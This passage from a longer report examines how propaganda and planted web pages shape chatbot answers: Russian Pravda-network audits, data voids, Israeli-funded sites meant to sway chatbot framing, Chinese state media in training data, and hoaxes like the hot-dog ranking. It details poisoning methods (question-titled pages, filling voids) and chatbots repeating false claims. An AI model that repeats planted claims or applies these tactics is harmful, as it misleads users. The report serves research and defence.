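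Two other audits from 2026 produced higher figures. Euronews's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) describes one by the British think tank Demos, which took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice and collected 3,000 answers from five models. The foundation poses as a human rights organisation, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported the claims, 52 per cent refuted them, and 31 per cent used them without mentioning their source.

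The other audit, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), tested the worst case by choosing claims that Russian-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had hardly covered. One was the false claim that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated such claims in about 70 per cent of their answers.

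| Audit | Where the questions came from | Size | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, for NewsGuard | 15 false stories the network had spread | 10 chatbots | Repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions, ten of them on narrow claims | 4 chatbots, 416 answers | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Demos, as reported by Euronews | 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet | 5 models, 3,000 answers | Supporting the claim | 17% |
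| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 2 models, 128 answers each | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda and ordinary news, turned into 6,000 questions by software | 5 models, nearly 90,000 answers | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

### Why the rates differ so much

The choice of questions matters most. The overall rate in any audit is an average of the rates for different kinds of question, weighted by how many of each the auditors asked. The published counts from Alyukov and colleagues show how far this can move a result. They give these shares of answers that cited a Pravda site:

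| Kind of question | All four chatbots | Copilot alone |
|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims | 0% | 0% |
| NewsGuard's questions | 9% | 20% |
| Details found only in pro-Kremlin sources | 13% | 50% |

Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations to the network, Grok produced six, and ChatGPT and Gemini produced none. Depending on which results they selected, an auditor could truthfully report that chatbots never cite the network or that a leading chatbot cites it half the time.

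A leading question raises the rate of repeated falsehoods in two ways. One question in NewsGuard's set asks whether President Zelensky spent 14.2 million euros of military aid on a retreat that Hitler used. The question contains the falsehood, and a chatbot may go along with it. The details also become search terms. A search for Zelensky, Hitler and that exact sum will mostly find pages that tell the story or debunk it, while a neutral question about how Ukraine has spent its military aid would lead to thousands of news reports. People do ask leading questions after seeing a rumour on social media, so a test should include some, but the resulting rate doesn't show what most users see.

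The same objection applies to the Demos study. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* accepts that a chatbot will play along with leading questions about invented stories roughly one time in six, but denies that this shows Russia built the websites to deceive AI.

Small samples add uncertainty. Chatbots often search the same web, so they tend to get the same stories wrong. In the extreme case, every chatbot repeats a given story or none does, and an audit of 15 stories has only 15 independent results, however many answers it collects. The standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the result, is then

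√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of stories. For NewsGuard's audit this is √(0.33 × 0.67 / 15), or about 0.12. Allowing two standard errors either way, the true rate for stories of that kind could lie anywhere from 9 to 57 per cent. The 5 per cent that Alyukov and colleagues found with 13 questions could mean anything up to about 17 per cent. These ranges are too wide, because chatbots don't agree that closely in practice, but they overlap. With 6,000 questions, the margin around a rate of 10 per cent is less than one percentage point.

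Earlier audits found high rates mostly because the auditors had picked questions likely to cause trouble. Greene and Shapiro say this work overstated the problem mainly because it lacked scale. That is only partly right, because a small sample makes a rate less certain but is as likely to make it too low as too high. The real advantage of their study is that software drew the questions from a large body of material by a fixed procedure, so nobody could pick the most alarming ones. However, a broad average can hide a few subjects on which chatbots do very badly.

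The rates also depend on how answers are scored. When asked about Volnoye, Claude said that Russia's Ministry of Defence had claimed to have captured the village, but that it had found only Russian state media reporting this and no independent confirmation. The Global Disinformation Index counts that answer as repeating the claim, although it is close to what a careful journalist would write. If only answers that presented a claim as true had counted, the rates would have been about 20 per cent for Claude and 34 per cent for Mistral. When the researchers asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, its answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact.

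Audits that count citations produce different figures. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that almost a fifth of chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources attributed to the Russian state. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, counted citations of propaganda aligned with any US adversary and found them in most answers about international conflicts. Some citations of state media may be appropriate, because TASS, for example, is a good source for what the Russian government said.

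### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, which are topics on which few reliable pages exist. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd applied the term to search engines in 2019. Newspapers have no reason to debunk the claim that the Pentagon runs 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia unless somebody important makes it. If a chatbot searches for the claim, it may find only the sites that made it up and those that copied them.

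The process goes roughly like this:

1. A pro-Russian Telegram channel invents a story about laboratories in Armenia.
2. The Pravda network copies it, translates it into English and publishes it on several sites.
3. A search engine adds those pages to its index.
4. Somebody asks a chatbot about the laboratories, and the chatbot searches for the words in the question.
5. Since no reliable outlet has covered the story, the Pravda pages come near the top.
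6. The chatbot reads them and writes an answer. A cautious chatbot says that it can't confirm the story, and a less cautious one repeats it.

When newspapers have covered a subject thoroughly, the process usually fails at the fifth step because better pages fill the search results. This fits the finding that the chatbots never cited the Pravda network when asked the three questions about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had groomed the chatbots, citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

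The evidence from Alyukov and colleagues supports data voids as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out manipulation as fully as their title suggests. A void explains why there was nothing better to find, but somebody still had to publish the false page. They argue that an operator who wanted to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas the Pravda network copies everything. But copying everything is an easy way to fill voids without having to find them, because among millions of articles, some will be the only English pages on their subject.

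If this is right, most of the network's output doesn't help it. One page can be enough on a subject with little other coverage, while another hundred copies on a crowded subject may not displace established newspapers. Covering many subjects would help the network more than repeating the same one. Riddle, which publishes analysis of Russia, similarly treats the apparently conflicting audits as compatible, since chatbots are weakest on obscure subjects in all of them.

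Blocking the sites may help less than expected. Euromaidan Press says the network keeps adding web addresses, so a blocklist soon goes out of date. The Global Disinformation Index tested a blocklist of 191 Russian-aligned sites on Claude. In 34 matched pairs of answers, the listed sites turned up in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Other pages may also have carried the same claims.

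### Wikipedia and X

Chatbots can also pick up the network's claims from sites that people trust. In their 2025 study, DFRLab and CheckFirst found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A claim may therefore reach a chatbot as a sentence in an encyclopedia, with the original source visible only in a footnote. Developers also train models on Wikipedia, which supplied about 3 per cent of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3.

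The links look less like a campaign on closer inspection. Of the 1,907 links, 922 were on Russian-language Wikipedia, 580 on the Ukrainian edition and 133 on the English one. Most pointed to crimea-news.com, one of the network's oldest sites. The Wikipedia pages included biographies, regional politics and chronologies of the war, and the Ukrainian ones often recorded Russian losses, which would be an odd subject for Russian propaganda. DFRLab suspects coordination because similar biographies appeared in several languages, but volunteer editors who cited the first page they found about a local event would leave much the same pattern. Nobody has linked the edits to the network's owners.

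The researchers looked at Community Notes, the corrections that users add to misleading posts on X, and found 153 that mentioned Pravda sites. Most mentioned them to debunk a claim or point out its Russian origin, so a count of links can't measure influence. About 25 of the notes dealt with the same false claim, that Ukraine had secretly paid Hollywood actors.

DFRLab and CheckFirst also asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for material from the network. None of the four refused or warned users about the network, even when the sources they listed included reports exposing it. The researchers call this a simple test, and it did not measure how often people get such material without asking for it.

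### The false video about James Talarico

In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated a false accusation against a candidate for the US Senate. The accusation didn't come from the Pravda network, but it shows how a data void works when news is only hours old.

On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, somebody posted a video of a man accusing the Democratic candidate James Talarico of misconduct and claiming to be his former student. The accusation was false and the video was probably AI-generated. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported the next day that the real person named in the video had said he wasn't the man shown. More than 850,000 people saw the video in its first day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika, a company that studies social networks, and other researchers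 traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers. In 2024, the group made a similar accusation against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that such videos misused real people's names and photographs to attack two Democratic Senate candidates.

The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of abuse. Gemini, Copilot and the AI Overview at the top of Google's search results repeated the false claim. The sources AI Overview listed didn't mention it. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards in September, and neither answered NewsGuard's questions.

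The wording of the question also matters, because someone had accused Talarico in a fake video. An honest answer would have been yes, with an explanation that the accusation was invented. At that point there was little authoritative reporting that the accusation was false. NewsGuard's test is good evidence that the tools failed that morning, but it doesn't show how many voters asked the question or how long the error lasted.

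The Council on Foreign Relations says it's unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or benefiting from them by accident. Unlike the Pravda network, the group was plainly reaching a human audience, since 850,000 people watched one of its videos in a day.

### Retrieved or learned?

A chatbot's answer alone doesn't show whether it learned a false story in training or retrieved it from the web. To find out, testers can ask about a story that appears only in the network's articles, first with web search on and then with it off. If the story disappears when search is off, the chatbot was retrieving it. If it remains, the testers also need to put the question to an older model, trained before the story existed, and ask the chatbot about a similar story that they invented and never published. If the chatbot confirms the invented story too, it is agreeing with whatever the question suggests.

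None of the audits is known to have done all this. Alyukov and colleagues left web search at its default setting, so a search ran only when the chatbot started one, because they wanted to see what ordinary users see. Greene and Shapiro's three measures (agreement, missing corrections and citations) don't separate the two causes either. A cited Pravda page suggests retrieval, but a missing citation doesn't prove that the model had learned the story. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude searched in two ways, one of which produced no citations, and the AI Overview about Talarico cited pages that didn't contain the claim.

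Most of the available evidence still suggests that chatbots retrieve the network's articles when answering, rather than learning them in training. Seven of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's audit cited articles from the network, according to The Daily Declaration (2025), and NewsGuard's own summary refers to "retrieved data". In the Talarico case, the tools repeated a story less than a day old, which is too soon for companies to have retrained and released their models. A co-author of the Demos study also attributes its results to retrieval. Miller, in *AI Manipulation*, says that planting pages for chatbots to find works "without touching the model at all".

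The best attempt to look for an effect on model weights is DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), which examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. The archive held 37 articles from the network's main English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a sitemap, a list of all its pages, which makes it easy for crawlers to copy. Still, 40,000 pages would be only one in 50,000 of the roughly 2 billion in a monthly release.

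DFRLab tested whether a model had memorised an article by giving it the opening sentence and letting it continue. This works best on a base model, which predicts the next words and has not been trained to behave as a chatbot. The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the few large base models available to the public. It reproduced a January 2023 RT article almost word for word, which shows that state media can get into training data. But the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the Pravda network had published most of its articles, so the test could not show whether those articles also get into training data.

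The presence of the 40,000 pages in Common Crawl doesn't show that a model learned anything from them. Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model couldn't reproduce any of the material that DFRLab tried. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them.

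DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models, citing the experiment, described earlier, in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. The comparison is misleading because the experimenters used a rare phrase, so hardly anything in the clean data contradicted what they planted, whereas Pravda's articles about Ukraine compete with an enormous amount of other writing on the war. The risk is greater for obscure claims and for languages with less text on the web, since there is less competing material in the training data. Even in those cases, developers often remove duplicates before training, which would undo much of the network's copying.

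*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and sites under EU sanctions from its training data. They believed they were the first to filter Russian state propaganda this way. If so, earlier developers relied on general quality filters, which may have missed it.

### A question is not a trigger

Of the five questions, the one without a firm answer for the Pravda network is whether it changed any model's weights. Retrieval explains the audit results, and researchers could test the weights question properly on a newer base model with a later training cut-off.

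The campaign does not rely on a trigger. A narrow question about laboratories in Armenia brings up material that a general question doesn't, but only because the planted page covers that subject. The same words added to an unrelated request, such as one for a recipe, would not make the answer pro-Russian. The people who invented the stories chose what they wanted chatbots to say but had little control over the result, since the chatbots in NewsGuard's audit debunked the stories more often than they repeated them. The chatbots behaved normally on most other subjects, so a user who never asked about an obscure rumour would probably never notice a problem.

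Deleting a retrieved page should end its effect on a chatbot's answers, but the network publishes the same article at many addresses, which makes it difficult to delete every copy. Its stories also come from Telegram channels and state media that would remain online if every Pravda site closed. To stop a chatbot from repeating a story, an operator may do better to get a reliable page on the subject into the search results than to try to remove all the copies.

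## Other governments' material in chatbot answers and training data

Material from governments other than Russia's also turns up in chatbots' answers. Israel has paid American firms to publish websites that chatbots might cite, and one of the contracts names GPT. The intention is well documented, but the effect is not. Text from China's state media is common in the Chinese web pages that developers use for training, and an experiment has shown that such text makes a model more favourable to the Chinese government. The evidence of an effect is much better here than in the Israeli case, but there is no evidence that anyone intended it.

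### Clock Tower X

Much of the evidence about Israel's work comes from filings under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a US law that requires people who do political or publicity work for a foreign government to disclose their contracts and what they publish. Clock Tower X, a firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025. According to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025), the advertising company Havas, acting on behalf of the State of Israel, gave the firm a $6 million contract that ran until the end of that year.

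Most of the contract was for ordinary publicity. Responsible Statecraft reports that at least 80 per cent of the content had to suit young audiences on TikTok, YouTube, podcasts and similar outlets, with a target of 50 million impressions a month. But the firm also had to supply websites "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", a clumsy phrase that almost certainly means influencing how chatbots present a subject. No document stating such an aim has surfaced from the owners of Russia's Pravda network.

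The work has since grown. A June filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists monthly payments of $4.5 million from April to October, or $31.5 million in all. It states the aim as a nationwide campaign against antisemitism, labels every payment "Digital Advertising" and doesn't mention AI. The news site Drop Site puts the contract at $46.5 million and describes it as an attempt to influence chatbots. Nobody outside the firm knows how much of the money went to the websites, but the filing suggests that most of it paid for advertisements.

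The campaign uses nine websites, according to *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, AllMind's summary of an Axios report. One of them, Allyvia, promotes the military relationship between the United States and Israel. Its article *Israel's Next Step* (2026) argues that ending American military aid would tighten the alliance. A line at the foot of the article discloses that Clock Tower X distributes it on behalf of the State of Israel.

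Anyone who scrolls down the page will see that line, which the law requires, but a chatbot's summary of the page may omit it. Responsible Statecraft, in its account of Drop Site's investigation, reports that chatbots frequently cited the websites without mentioning that the sites belonged to an Israeli campaign.

### The Hanover Institute

In August 2026, journalists found a second project, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which publishes unsigned reports about Israel, Gaza and antisemitism. Piro, a New York advertising agency, runs it for Havas, which acts for the Israeli government's advertising agency. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, which credits Politico with the discovery, counted more than 100 articles less than a month after the launch. The Jerusalem Post reports that over 30 came out on 12 August and over 30 more the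 next day. Responsible Statecraft ran 12 of the articles through the AI-writing detector GPTZero, which flagged 11 as AI-written with high confidence. Such detectors make mistakes, but a small agency would struggle to write 30 reports a day without AI.

Every headline contains a question, such as "Who Is the Aggressor in the Israel-Palestine Conflict?" This format suits retrieval because a search engine looks for pages close to what the user typed, and a page titled with the user's own question is among the closest matches. Newspapers everywhere have covered the war in Gaza, so the topic is far from a data void, but few of them have run an article headed "Does Hamas Account for Deaths Caused by Hamas Itself?" A site with a page for every such question may rank well for some of them.

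Journalists inferred the Hanover Institute's purpose mainly from its output, and Piro's original contract doesn't confirm it. The work order attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) is for a $900,000 "Digital Storytelling Pilot". The largest item is $400,000 for making videos, and the order mentions neither chatbots nor the institute. In *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF*, Midlane (2026) describes the articles as a $100,000 campaign.

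The institute presents itself as a research body. According to The Jerusalem Post, it discloses the Israeli connection and says it publishes its data and methods and takes no policy positions. Some of its conclusions are cautious. For example, Hanover Institute's *Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?* (2026) states that research "does not settle" whether anti-Zionism is antisemitism. An audit of known falsehoods, like NewsGuard's, would miss the influence of a report like this, because any bias is in its choice of questions and evidence.

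For *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), the Hanover Institute put the same 20 questions about the banking family to ChatGPT and to Reddit's search. ChatGPT refuted the conspiracy theory every time, while Reddit's results affirmed it about seven to one. On this subject, at least, ChatGPT's answers already matched what the institute would want.

### Did any answers change?

The evidence consists of a few tests by journalists. Drop Site asked Perplexity whether enhancing military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited Parscale's websites. But Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* reports that its own prompts did not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the websites, and AllMind's summary reports the same result for Axios's test of ChatGPT.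 As for the Hanover Institute, Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* relays Politico's report that the campaign sought to boost content that ChatGPT and Perplexity may surface, but gives no result.

These tests show that some chatbots can find Parscale's websites, but not that the websites changed their answers. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" before Allyvia existed. To find out, somebody would have to compare its answers with and without the websites in the search results, as the Global Disinformation Index did for Russian-aligned sites.

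According to Quds News Network, a pro-Palestinian outlet, Parscale's firm says it has already influenced some answers but has released no data to support this. As a contractor, the firm has an obvious reason to make the claim. Responsible Statecraft went further and wrote that Drop Site had found chatbots "successfully trained" on the websites. But when a chatbot cites a website, that is evidence that it retrieved the site, not that it was trained on it.

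### State media in search results

Chatbots also cite governments' material that nobody prepared for chatbots. One reason, according to FDD, is that state media are free to read, while many Western newspapers charge for access or block AI companies' crawlers.

*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) provides figures that fit this explanation. It compared each outlet's share of AI citations with its share of web traffic. In 16 countries, when users asked in their national language, state-controlled outlets received 1.01 times the citations their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets with the same traffic received 0.61 times. The AI systems cited state outlets about 1.65 times as often as comparable commercial ones because they cited the commercial outlets unusually little, which is the result that paywalls and blocked crawlers would produce.

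State-controlled outlets received 16.7 per cent of the citations when the question was in the country's own language and 6.0 per cent when it was in English. Questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many citations of Chinese state outlets as questions in English, and for Russian the ratio was 5.3. In a second dataset, from the search-marketing company Ahrefs, the study found no significant preference for state media in any of the AI systems.

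### Chinese state text in training data

Retrieved articles do not change a model's weights, but state media in pretraining data can. The best evidence comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a set of six studies published in Nature.

They first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, which contains 189.5 million documents in Chinese. They compared these documents with two sets of state material: news articles scripted by the authorities, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the researchers' website, explains the comparison:

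1. Divide each document into overlapping sequences of five words.
2. Measure how many sequences it has in common with each state article, allowing for the length of both.
3. Count the document as a match if its highest similarity to any state article is at least 0.2.

If no sequence occurs twice in the same text, the similarity is

shared sequences / √(sequences in the document × sequences in the article)

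Some shops use the same formula to relate two products. To reach 0.2, a web page with 400 five-word sequences and a state article with 900 would need to share 120, because √(400 × 900) is 600 and 120/600 is 0.2. Unrelated texts rarely share even a few such sequences, so a match is good evidence of copying or of a common source.

About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched. The share was 24 per cent among documents that mentioned the Communist Party's plenums, the periodic meetings of its Central Committee. The researchers note that the collection contains about 41 times as many matching documents as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio may overstate the dominance of state media in practice, because developers often add a separate copy of Wikipedia to their training data, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.

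UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that only about 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news domains, and that other websites had copied the rest. Developers who excluded every known state outlet, as TildeOpen's did with Russian ones, would therefore keep most of this text unless they also filtered out copied phrases.

The problem may be worse in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages and finds that state media supply up to 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur.

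CulturaX is only a stand-in for commercial training data, which companies keep secret. To check whether commercial models had learned similar text, Waight and colleagues gave them the first half of distinctive phrases from state media and asked them to continue. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as high a share as for phrases from general web text. This suggests that they had learned such text, but official Chinese is full of set phrases, and a model could predict some endings without having memorised a particular article.

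### Training a model on state news

Waight and colleagues then tested whether state media could change a model's answers. They did extra pretraining on copies of Llama-2-13b, an older open model from Meta, each with one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted state news, other news from state-controlled media, or general web pages from CulturaX. They asked each copy about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with the original model's. If the extra text made no difference, each copy would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

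After extra pretraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to nearly 80 per cent of the questions in Chinese. Other state news had a smaller effect, and general web text had the smallest. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' account for general readers, includes an example in which the model answered that China was an autocracy before the extra pretraining and a democracy afterwards.

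The 80 per cent figure measures how often one answer was more favourable to the government than the other, even slightly, not how many answers praised it. The researchers acknowledge that the order of training also matters, because recently added text tends to influence a model more. They trained their model on thousands of state articles in a row at the end of its pretraining, while in a commercial model's training data the articles would be scattered among a much larger number of other pages. The experiment shows that state news pushes answers in the government's favour, and more strongly than other Chinese text does, but it can't show how far state news has pushed ChatGPT's answers.

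The effect also spread to other languages. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that it was largest in those with writing systems similar to Chinese, such as Japanese. Japanese shares many characters with Chinese, so training on Chinese articles also changes how the model handles some tokens in a Japanese question.

### One question, two languages

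If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable to its government in Chinese than in English. Nine people compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, then a common OpenAI model, without knowing which language each question was in. They judged the answer to the question in Chinese more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. When the questions were not about China, the result was no different from chance, so GPT-3.5 wasn't simply more polite in Chinese.

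In *Cross-National Audit*, Waight and colleagues extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their main language. For each country, they asked roughly 135 political questions in English and in the local language, and another AI model judged which answer was more favourable to the government. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers favoured its government.

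The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers repeated them on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation is strong, but it doesn't prove that state media caused the favourable answers, because countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth, in how much of their language is online, and in what people dare to write on their own websites.

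Messing also found that the newer models completed far more of the state-media phrases. Some of the increase may come from the test itself. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens and the older ones only 64. The scoring program looked for the phrase anywhere in the text, so longer answers had more chances to match.

Models made in China are a different case, because the government can give orders to their developers and doesn't need to plant material on the web to influence the models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* notes that regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that NewsGuard tested five Chinese models on ten false claims from state-affiliated media, and that the models repeated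 the claims or failed to correct them 60 per cent of the time. In Messing's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was overwhelmingly favourable to China in English as well as in Chinese.

### Influence without a campaign

The Chinese government had reasons to control its press long before chatbots existed. Officials script an article for Chinese readers, other websites copy it, a crawler collects the copies, and an American company trains a model on them. This can happen without anyone intending to influence the model. Censorship adds to the effect by removing criticism that the model would otherwise have learned from. Margaret Roberts, one of the researchers, told UC San Diego that their findings are "not evidence" that governments control media "with chatbots in mind".

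This doesn't qualify as poisoning, which, as defined earlier, has to be deliberate. It is closer to Stephen Merity's explanation of Tay, that the bot was offensive because its makers had collected offensive tweets. But if an official had the same article republished on a hundred websites so that crawlers would collect it, that would be poisoning, even though the model would learn the same thing. Only evidence from outside the text, such as a contract or a leaked plan, can distinguish the two cases, which is why one clumsy phrase in Clock Tower X's contract matters so much.

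Intent also affects what a developer can do. A filter for phrases from state media should keep working if the writers don't know or care that it exists, but a contractor with a monthly budget can reword the articles and register new websites to get around it. The researchers expect more governments to try deliberate poisoning now that they can see it might work.

### Is the language of the question a trigger?

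Asking in Chinese changes a model's answers about China, so the language of the question acts as a condition. Like a trigger, it can hide the effect, since a developer who tested a model only in English could miss much of the bias. But the effect does not carry over to unrelated requests as a trigger's would, because GPT-3.5's answers on other subjects were no more favourable in Chinese. Nobody planted the bias either; the model learned it from Chinese text, and questions in Chinese bring it out.

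The definition of a backdoor also requires that the trigger have no special effect on a clean model, and the training experiment had no clean model for comparison. The copy trained on general web text also became more favourable to the government, but that text came from CulturaX, which contains state media. To separate the effect of the language from that of the propaganda, researchers would have to remove the documents that match state media and train another copy on the rest.

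The Chinese and Israeli cases differ on the remaining questions. Chinese state news changed the weights of the experimental model and has very probably changed those of commercial models, but there is no sign that the Israeli websites have changed any model's weights. Neither government could dictate an answer, although Israel's contractors chose the questions they hoped to influence. If the contractors took their websites down, chatbots would soon be unable to retrieve the material. Deleting all Chinese state articles from the web, however, would not affect models already trained on them, and future models could still learn from copies in public archives.

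## Pranks and marketing aimed at AI answers

Journalists, pranksters and companies have changed what answer engines tell people by publishing material for them to find. In 2026 a reporter used one web page to make leading chatbots call him a champion hot-dog eater, and a Reddit group got a search engine to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Businesses use similar methods to sell products. The pranks are better documented than most government campaigns because the people responsible said what they had done and anyone could ask the same question. Most of these cases worked through retrieval, but some companies have tried to plant lasting notes in people's AI assistants.

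### How an answer engine picks its sources

Suppose a man asks an answer engine for the best dating app for divorced men over 50. The engine turns his question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages for each, with a snippet of about 25 words from every page. Some answer engines use only the snippets, while others fetch whole pages, cut them into passages and keep the few closest to the question. A language model then summarizes the snippets or passages and links to some of the pages.

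A common way to measure closeness is to turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. For a question q and a passage p,

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q · p means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |q| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in q. Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for dating apps and one for being over 50, and the question is (3, 4). A long review of dating apps in general is (5, 0), which gives a similarity of 15/(5 × 5), or 0.6. A stranger's comment about dating apps for older men is (3, 4), which gives 25/25, or 1, so the engine prefers the comment, although the calculation doesn't measure whether the comment is true.

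The number of pages an engine reads also matters. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that three experimental systems retrieved an average of 5.9, 12.5 and 28.4 different pages per question. On a popular subject, a false page competes with all the others, but in a data void it may be the only relevant page the model reads. The model can still refuse to answer, or warn the user that it found only one source.

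AI recommendations are vulnerable to manipulation even on popular subjects, because a fake restaurant can be listed alongside real ones, whereas a false date of birth has to replace the correct one.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account. Germain ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist, and filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had given permission. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews in Google's search results were repeating the ranking, but Claude did not treat it as genuine. Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke, so Germain added the words "this is not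 satire", and for a while the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously.

AI answers on this topic were easy to influence. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed no measurable search interest in it. Germain had deliberately chosen a silly topic after a search-marketing expert told him that companies were widely using the same trick.

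Germain also wrote about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched Google for these officers during the interview, and the AI Overview named two whom Germain had made up. This independent check makes his account better supported than most attackers' claims. He hasn't said how many times he asked each chatbot or how often it answered correctly, so the success rate is unknown.

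Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that put herself first, but the chatbot went on naming Germain as champion. He thinks this was mainly because his claim by then appeared on his own site, in several blog posts and in a BBC article about the hoax. The BBC article said the claim was false, but it still linked his name with hot dogs. Her failure suggests that Germain's trick worked partly because little or nothing else had been written on the subject when he published his claim.

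Publicity can also end a hoax. On the day Schneier's post appeared, a reader commented that he had asked Grok the question. Its answer explained the stunt and listed some of the press coverage, including Schneier's blog.

The chatbots must have found the article by searching, because a day is too short for retraining, as it was with the false video about James Talarico. Schneier's title, however, attributes the result to training data. If a later model trains on the article, its training data will probably also include many articles explaining that it was a hoax.

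*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a more systematic test, in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but posts on other topics mostly had no effect. The invented concept most likely got cited because it had no competing pages.

### Trump, Vance and the rabies hoax

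Members of the Reddit group r/poisonai write false statements, hoping that AI companies will feed them to their models. The group began in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). A running joke was that Vice President J.D. Vance had died of rabies. In a typical post, Trump died of the disease on 7 June after Vance, aged 205, infected him with a bite meant to give him superpowers.

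On 25 June, news sites reported that the search engine DuckDuckGo was presenting Trump's death as fact. The answer came from Search Assist, a feature that writes a short summary of what it finds on the web. DuckDuckGo says that each summary links to one or two sources. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), one source for this answer was an article on a site called WKNA49, which presented the story as real news. The other was an unrelated ABC News report. A user who saw the ABC link but didn't open it might well have thought that a major broadcaster had confirmed the death.

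Newspapers seldom print articles stating that a living president is alive, so the question of whether Trump is dead may be a data void even though they write about him every day. AdNews reports that the false answer appeared when people asked whether he was dead, a query that would naturally bring up pages about his death. Any report of what he did after 7 June would have contradicted the story, but Search Assist would have had to retrieve it and the model would have had to infer that he was alive.

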